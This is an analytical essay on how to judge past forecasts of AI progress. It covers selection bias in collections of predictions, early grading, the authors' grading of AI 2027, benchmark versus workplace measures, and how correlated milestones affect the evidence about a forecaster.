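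Forecasts made after that surprise were better. In a survey by the research group Epoch AI, participants predicted AI's scores on several benchmarks by the end of 2025. The group's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was almost exactly right on a set of very hard mathematics problems, at 40% against an actual 40.7%, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark. On simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%, so forecasters had expected about three-quarters of the rise from the starting score of 24.5%. These results don't look like a breakdown of forecasting, although the two big misses were again too low.

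Results from Metaculus are mixed. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The platform's forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 0.88 points on the AI questions and by 1.25 on all questions, though Alexander notes that the AI questions may just have been harder. A study published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks. In its own analysis, Metaculus rejected a claim that its AI forecasts were close to chance, pointing out that their Brier score of 0.207 is better than a coin flip. That score corresponds to a skill score of only 0.17 against constant 50% forecasts.

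The evidence suggests that forecasters tended to underestimate AI progress on benchmarks, at least up to 2023. The evidence that they underestimated AI progress in general is much weaker, because few of these tests covered robots, business adoption or laws, where progress may well have been slower than people expected. For example, Angry Birds and folding laundry were both on the 2016 list, and AI missed the forecast date for each.

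If AI forecasts were too low while forecasts about other fast-changing technologies were not, that would suggest a fault specific to AI forecasting, provided the questions compared were similar in difficulty and time horizon. The 2022 panel's forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture were too high, so its members were not pessimistic about all technology. The million-contract study of four prediction platforms allows a wider comparison because it covers 12 fields, and EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports systematic bias in some highly consequential ones.

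The best test would be a series of short forecasts that don't overlap in time. Forecasters who learn from their mistakes can be badly surprised once, but they should not keep missing in a predictable direction afterwards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and markets. If a panel's median forecasts had no bias, they would miss in the same direction five rounds in a row about 6% of the time, and eight rounds in a row less than 1% of the time. Eight rounds at six-month intervals would take four years, and each would have to resolve before the panel made its next forecasts.

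## Judging past predictions about AI progress by individuals

Members of a panel all answer the same questions, but individuals choose what to predict, and someone else usually decides later which of their remarks to grade. In 2026, three collections of AI predictions led to three different verdicts, largely because the collectors gathered different kinds of claims.

### Three collections with three verdicts

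AI Forecast Ledger records what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. On September 4, 2026, it listed 11, of which five were settled. Only one of the five had come true, a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were wrong: Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Amodei's about AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a forecast by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

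People are much more likely to repeat a dramatic claim, such as that AI will outsmart every human next year, than a claim that benchmark scores will rise about as much as they did last year, and the dramatic claim is much less likely to come true. The 20% success rate therefore reflects the kind of claim that gets repeated more than the people who made the claims. It is also imprecise, since someone whose claims came true half the time would have a 19% chance of getting at most one of five right. The list also changes. On August 15 AI Forecast Ledger had 12 forecasts, with the same hit and four misses, so the September list had one fewer open forecast.

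Grady's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* collects forecasts from the past seventy years that have failed or are still open. In one version, 20 of the 34 forecasts had closed, and Grady judged all 20 incorrect. The archive leaves out forecasts that came true. It includes two failed forecasts by Yudkowsky, from 1996 and 2001, but not the Olympiad bet. The archive gives examples of confident experts being wrong, but without a count of the successes it can't show how often they are.

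Even some of the failed forecasts may not be recorded accurately. The archive includes a 1970 forecast by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced it to a Life magazine article whose author also called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky said the quotation was made up. The archive also includes Herbert Simon's claim that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but Simon went on to say in the original passage that people would keep an advantage in some jobs, including face-to-face services. Muehlhauser concluded that early AI researchers were too optimistic, but that later writers often exaggerate how much.

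Todd concluded the opposite in October 2026, that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. He mostly compared numerical forecasts with the results of the previous 18 months. For example, the median forecast in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Problem in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have done so in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

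Todd's finding doesn't contradict the Ledger's, because most of his forecasts concern benchmark scores and revenue, and few of the Ledger's do. The Ledger also counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would count it as fairly close. He found that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Both approaches are reasonable, because someone planning around a date needs to know whether it held, while someone choosing between a forecast of two years and one of thirty cares more about how far off a forecast was.

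The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, offers a more complete record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them.

| Collection | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forecast Ledger | The "loudest" public predictions | 1 of 5 settled predictions came true |
| Grady's archive | Predictions that failed or are open | Every closed prediction failed |
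| Todd's comparison | Mostly numerical forecasts, checked after 18 months | Almost everyone was too slow |
| State of AI Report | Every prediction in its 2018–2025 editions | 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses |

The report's success rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses and 67% if they count as hits. The forecasters choose how difficult their predictions are and also grade them, but readers would notice if they dropped a failure. For people who never published a list of predictions, a collector can at least choose whom to grade without looking at their results, as Luu did in *Futurist predictions*.

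### What a database of AI timelines shows about selection

Sampling problems also affected the best-known study of when people expect human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a timeline. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like past predictions that had failed.

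AI Impacts had only 65 predictions left after cleaning the data. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes removing duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, entries that appeared to have been collected in a biased way, and survey results that the database had counted as single predictions.

Counting a survey as one prediction can give a misleading view of what people expected in a given period. All six individuals in the cleaned data who made predictions before 1980 expected human-level AI within 30 years. But in a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, which Muehlhauser describes, only 27% expected it within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. The six public statements alone make the field look far more optimistic than it was.

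People with exciting views are probably more likely to announce them. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates about a decade later. This estimate is rough, because about half of the surveys showed no clear difference and the groups were hard to match. The people in the database also influenced one another. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

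Armstrong and Sotala's finding about experts came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their database had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. As a result, Kurzweil and four others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed this was an error. In Armstrong's new analysis, 54% of researchers working on general AI predicted it would arrive in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers, though the groups were small.

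The comparison with failed predictions had a subtler flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains with an example. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, ten people each predicted AI in 10 years, ten in 20 years and ten in 30 years. If there is still no AI by the end of 2010, all 30 predictions from 1980 have failed, along with 20 from 1990 and ten from 2000. Half of these 60 failures are 10-year predictions and only a sixth are 30-year ones, although people made equal numbers of each.

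Failed predictions therefore have shorter timelines than average, even if nobody's habits have changed. Armstrong and Sotala found that failed predictions look just like the whole set, which implies that recent predictions had shorter timelines than older ones. That is a reason to doubt that old and new predictions are alike, so the similarity Armstrong and Sotala found can't show that new predictions will fail in the same way. AI Impacts compared predictions from before and after 2000 directly and found them similar, which is better evidence that people haven't learned much.

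### Claims whose deadlines have not arrived

A claim that something will happen by 2030, like the survey milestones described earlier, can come true early but can fail only at the deadline. The settled claims in a collection are therefore not a representative sample of all its claims, and the direction of the error depends on how the claims were collected.

Suppose a collector records 100 claims at the start of 2026, all with a deadline at the end of 2030. Half will come true, spread evenly over the five years. After two years, 20 have come true and none has failed, so the success rate among settled claims is 100%.

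Suppose another collector records 50 dramatic claims about the next year, of which 20% will come true, and 50 claims about the next ten years, of which 60% will. After one year, ten of the one-year claims have come true and 40 have failed. Three of the ten-year claims have come true early. The success rate among resolved claims is 13 out of 53, or 25%, although 40% of all the claims will eventually come true.

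| Collection | Settled so far | Success rate so far | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 five-year claims, after two years | 20 true, 0 failed | 100% | 50% |
| 50 one-year and 50 ten-year claims, after one year | 13 true, 40 failed | 25% | 40% |
| The same mixed claims, keeping only failures | 0 true, 40 failed | 0% | 40% |

The Ledger resembles the mixed collection. Its settled claims had deadlines up to 2025, and six others are still open. Its final success rate will be between 9% (1 of 11), if all six fail, and 64% (7 of 11), if they all come true.

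A claim that something won't happen has the opposite problem, because it can be proven wrong at any time but can't be proven right before the deadline. One of the Ledger's open entries is the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is a decade away. If that means at least a decade, grading it early can only count against him.

Todd graded several forecasts before their deadlines. In 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. Since the best score on a benchmark can't fall, he could grade this forecast as too low in October 2026, but a forecast of 99% couldn't be graded as too high until the end of the year. Grading early therefore makes it more likely to find that forecasters underestimated progress, but it can't explain the size of Todd's error. AI scored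 94% by September 2026, close to the 97% he had predicted for 2030.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, graded herself even earlier. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that the AI completes at a given success rate. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the 50% time horizon at the end of the year was about 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. The 95% confidence interval for the measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and 12 hours was still below her median, so her verdict relied on a forecast of progress over the rest of the year.

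The simplest remedy is to count only claims whose deadlines have passed, including those that came true early, and to report short and long deadlines separately. This leaves out most long-term claims. If a forecaster gave probabilities, a grader can also work out what those probabilities implied for the time that has passed. Assuming the event is equally likely each year if it hasn't happened yet, a 60% chance within five years implies a 31% chance within the first two, and a rival's 20% implies 9%. If the event hasn't happened after two years, the evidence favors the rival by only 0.91 ÷ 0.69, or 1.3 to 1.

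Calling an open claim "on track" requires a rule for what that means. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades an essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and lists the evidence that would change each verdict. This makes the interim grades easier to challenge, but an "on track" grade still shouldn't count as a success.

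### How the authors of AI 2027 graded their scenario

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. It made many dated, numerical predictions, so its authors could check progress before the main events were due. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each numerical prediction a pace multiplier, where 1 means progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

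OpenAI's valuation shows roughly how this works. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out, and in the scenario leading valuations reached $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI actually reached $500 billion in October, after about six months, so the pace was about a third of what the scenario predicted. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It actually rose only to 74.5%, which by a similar calculation gives a pace of about 0.2. However, OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

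The overall result depends on how the multipliers are averaged. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first, they got between 0.58 and 0.66, depending on whether they used means or medians. When they gave every prediction equal weight, the mean was 0.75 and the median 0.84. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. If those seven averaged exactly 1, the other eight must have averaged about 0.53 to give a mean of 0.75.

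They preferred the category average because they were less uncertain about the growth of computing power than about what AI could do with it. The category average also makes statistical sense, because seven predictions about computing power depend on much the same investments and so provide less information than seven unrelated ones. But anyone who chooses between averages after seeing the results can pick a convenient one, so it would have been better to publish the weights with the scenario. The authors chose the average that made their scenario look less accurate, though it fit their own views, since their expected dates for advanced AI had moved later during 2025.

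The choice makes a large difference to the implied dates. In the scenario, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence takes up the whole of 2027. Stretching the time since April 2025 by each pace gives:

| Pace | Start of the rise | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 0.65 | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 0.75 | Summer 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 0.84 | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |

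Lifland and Kokotajlo used a pace of 0.65 in their February 2026 grading. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July they added that newer data put the pace at about 0.75. By October, Todd cited a later estimate of 0.7 to 0.9. The early grades covered less than nine months of progress, so changes of this size are unsurprising.

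A pace below 1 doesn't necessarily mean the authors were too optimistic. According to Todd, the scenario described the path they considered most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. If delays are more likely than accelerations, events will usually fall behind such a path. The scenario also didn't give a probability for each prediction, so nobody can calculate its Brier score.

Self-grading creates further problems. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, graded its prediction of how much AI speeds up AI research, which nobody had measured well. The pace for this quantity came out low mainly because the group had lowered its own estimate for early 2025. In a reply to a reader, it explained that its original estimate predated a METR study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. An outside grader might have left this quantity out. The pace on time horizons was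 1.04 measured against a central run of the group's 2025 model, but 0.66 against the curve it had originally published, which contained an error. A grader working only from the published text has to use 0.66.

The authors also found that most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on pace. They admitted that one was easy because it was already true at publication. Another said that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. The authors hadn't seen especially heavy use of these programs, but considered the prediction correct in spirit. Kurzweil's graders also had to choose between judging a prediction's exact words and judging its general idea. The authors did mark down their prediction that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, since the real lead was between zero and two months.

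Some of AI 2027's most important claims can't be graded yet. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that there is no accepted way to measure whether a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably has the goals its developer intended. The numerical grades therefore provide little evidence about the scenario's warnings of loss of control.

### Technical and political claims in "What 2026 Looks Like"

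Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In December 2026 Nardo checked its claims and found that the technical ones had held up, while most of those about politics and culture had not.

Kokotajlo predicted that text-predicting models would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while reasoning, then work as agents. He expected revenue in 2023 to be high enough to pay for training runs costing over $100 million. He also predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use around 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which Nardo counts as correct. These predictions were risky in 2021, when few people expected chatbots to become a large business.

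But he also predicted a surge in AI propaganda, which he now says happened less than he feared. He expected the internet to split into separate ideological networks, including a Christian one, and it didn't. He says he was probably wrong that AI persuasion would change people's political views. Nardo sees a similar pattern in AI 2027, in which China merges its AI developers' efforts by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

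This fits Nardo's view that extending trends works better for AI capabilities than for politics, though the scenario is weaker evidence for that view than the number of claims suggests. Most of the technical successes follow from the idea that larger language models would keep becoming more useful, and most of the political failures follow from the idea that AI would become very good at persuading people. Kokotajlo was right about the first idea and apparently wrong about the second, which is closer to one success and one failure than to many of each. This doesn't show that he is bad at political forecasting in general, but his technical record is no reason to trust his political forecasts either.

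### Benchmarks and workplaces give different verdicts

Even a technical prediction can succeed by one measure and fail by another. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compared forecasts of AI's 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, with data that OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. The original AI 2027 scenario implied horizons more than 100 times as long as those in either company's data.

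Naam also converted models' scores on a general index of AI capability into METR time horizons. For the best model on September 1, this gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the companies' figures were about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks that a computer can grade, while real work is messier.

The argument deserves weight, but part of the gap may come from the conversion. Todd reports that METR's own 80% time horizon reached three hours in April. It would have had to double about every seven weeks to reach 26.7 hours by September, but Cotra says it had been doubling a little less than twice a year up to 2025. A comparison with METR's direct measurements would be more convincing.

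Naam also discusses the objection that some workplace tasks are impossible. This could matter a lot at an 80% threshold. If 15% of the requests in a company's data were impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, an AI would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Its measured time horizon could then be a few minutes even if it usually completed much longer tasks.

A forecast about METR's benchmark should be graded on that benchmark, regardless of workplace results. But AI 2027 also predicted that AI would speed up AI research, and workplace data are closer to that claim than a benchmark is. A fair grader can therefore find that AI 2027 was roughly right about test scores but unproven, or too fast, about useful work. Naam disagrees with AI 2027 mostly about whether test scores or useful work matter for what comes next.

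Other track records also depend on which quantity is graded. Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament described earlier underestimated progress on benchmarks, but Open Philanthropy reported that they overestimated computing power and research publications, and somewhat overestimated economic indicators. Todd likewise notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

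Cotra's older model of AI timelines got most of its inputs right, but its forecast was still wrong. In a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Alexander found that the model was close on AI spending and the price of computing. But it assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the actual rate by about 243. Giving one point for each correct input would understate this error, which mattered most.

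### Ten milestones or one trend

Suppose Clara gave each of ten AI milestones a 70% chance of happening by 2026, David gave each a 30% chance, and all ten happened. If the milestones were independent, Clara's forecasts gave the full result a probability of 0.7¹⁰ and David's gave it 0.3¹⁰. The ratio is

(0.7 ÷ 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800,

so the evidence would favor Clara by about 4,800 to 1. If a single trend decided all ten, they would amount to one event, and the evidence would favor her by only 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.3 to 1. For a reader who began with no preference between the two forecasters, that means a 70% chance that Clara had the better view.

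Most real cases lie between these extremes. If the milestones fell into independent groups whose members always happened together, the ratios would be:

| Independent groups | Evidence in Clara's favor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 13 to 1 |
| 5 | 69 to 1 |
| 10 | 4,800 to 1 |

Milestones can also be partly independent without forming separate groups. Suppose Clara and David agree that each milestone has a 90% chance if AI progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow, and that the milestones are otherwise independent. Clara puts the chance of fast progress at 75% and David puts it at 25%, so Clara gives each milestone a 70% chance and David gives it 30%. If all ten happen, progress was almost certainly fast, and the evidence favors Clara by 3 to 1. A hundred more milestones from the same period couldn't raise that ratio, because the two forecasters disagree only about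 whether progress would be fast.

This is why forecasts repeated in separate years are stronger evidence. If David could update his forecast after seeing the first milestone happen, he would raise his probability for the second from 30% to 70%, and Clara would raise hers to 87%. They would then disagree much less, so later successes would do little to show which of them forecasts better. If David stayed at 30% while milestones kept happening, each year would add new evidence against him.

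Updating also removes the need to guess at the correlation. The probability of a series of outcomes is the probability of the first, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. A forecast made after the previous outcome is known already takes it into account, so a grader can multiply the yearly probabilities even if the outcomes depend on each other. The grader can't do this with ten forecasts made on the same day. If Clara said 70% and David 30% in each of five successive years, and the forecast event happened every time, the evidence would favor Clara by 69 to 1.

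Repeated forecasts also show whether someone learns, which a single list of misses would not. Todd says that in early 2025 he was unsure whether AI would follow its long-run trend or the faster one since 2024, so he often predicted something in between. By the end of the year he had switched to the faster trend, and he reports that his forecasts improved.

### Steps for judging one person's record

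A grader can apply these checks in order, and Kokotajlo's record is a useful test because both of his scenarios survive in full.

1. **Sample.** Find everything the person predicted in some fixed set of places, such as all their published scenarios or all their interviews in one year. Kokotajlo's two scenarios are complete texts, so a grader doesn't have to rely on famous quotations. The grader should still check what else he predicted over the same years.

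2. **Deadlines.** Separate claims whose deadlines have passed from those that are still open. The predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like* are nearly all due. In AI 2027, the most dramatic events are not, so the scenario's success in describing 2025 shouldn't count as evidence that they happened.

3. **Baseline.** Compare the person with a forecast of no change and with an extended trend. On SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 points, while AI 2027 missed by 10.5. Over longer periods the trend is the harder test, but the grader has to say which trend. If a score rose from 5% to 10% last year, a straight line gives 15% for this year, while another doubling gives 20%. Todd says he underestimated AI partly by thinking in straight lines. Where the choice is unclear, the grader should report both.

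4. **Outcome measure.** Use the measure the person named, then report separately how they did on the outcome that readers care about. For AI 2027 this means giving results for benchmarks, revenue and workplace use without averaging them into one verdict.

5. **Separate bets.** Ask how many different things had to go right. Kokotajlo's technical successes from 2021 mostly reflect one bet on larger language models, and AI 2027 partly extends the same bet. The second scenario still adds evidence because he wrote it four years later, when he could have expected the trend to stop.

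By these standards, Kokotajlo has one of the better public records on AI capabilities, mainly because he described the path from chatbots to agents so early. His record doesn't show that he can predict how governments will react, and it is too early to tell whether he can predict when superintelligence will arrive.
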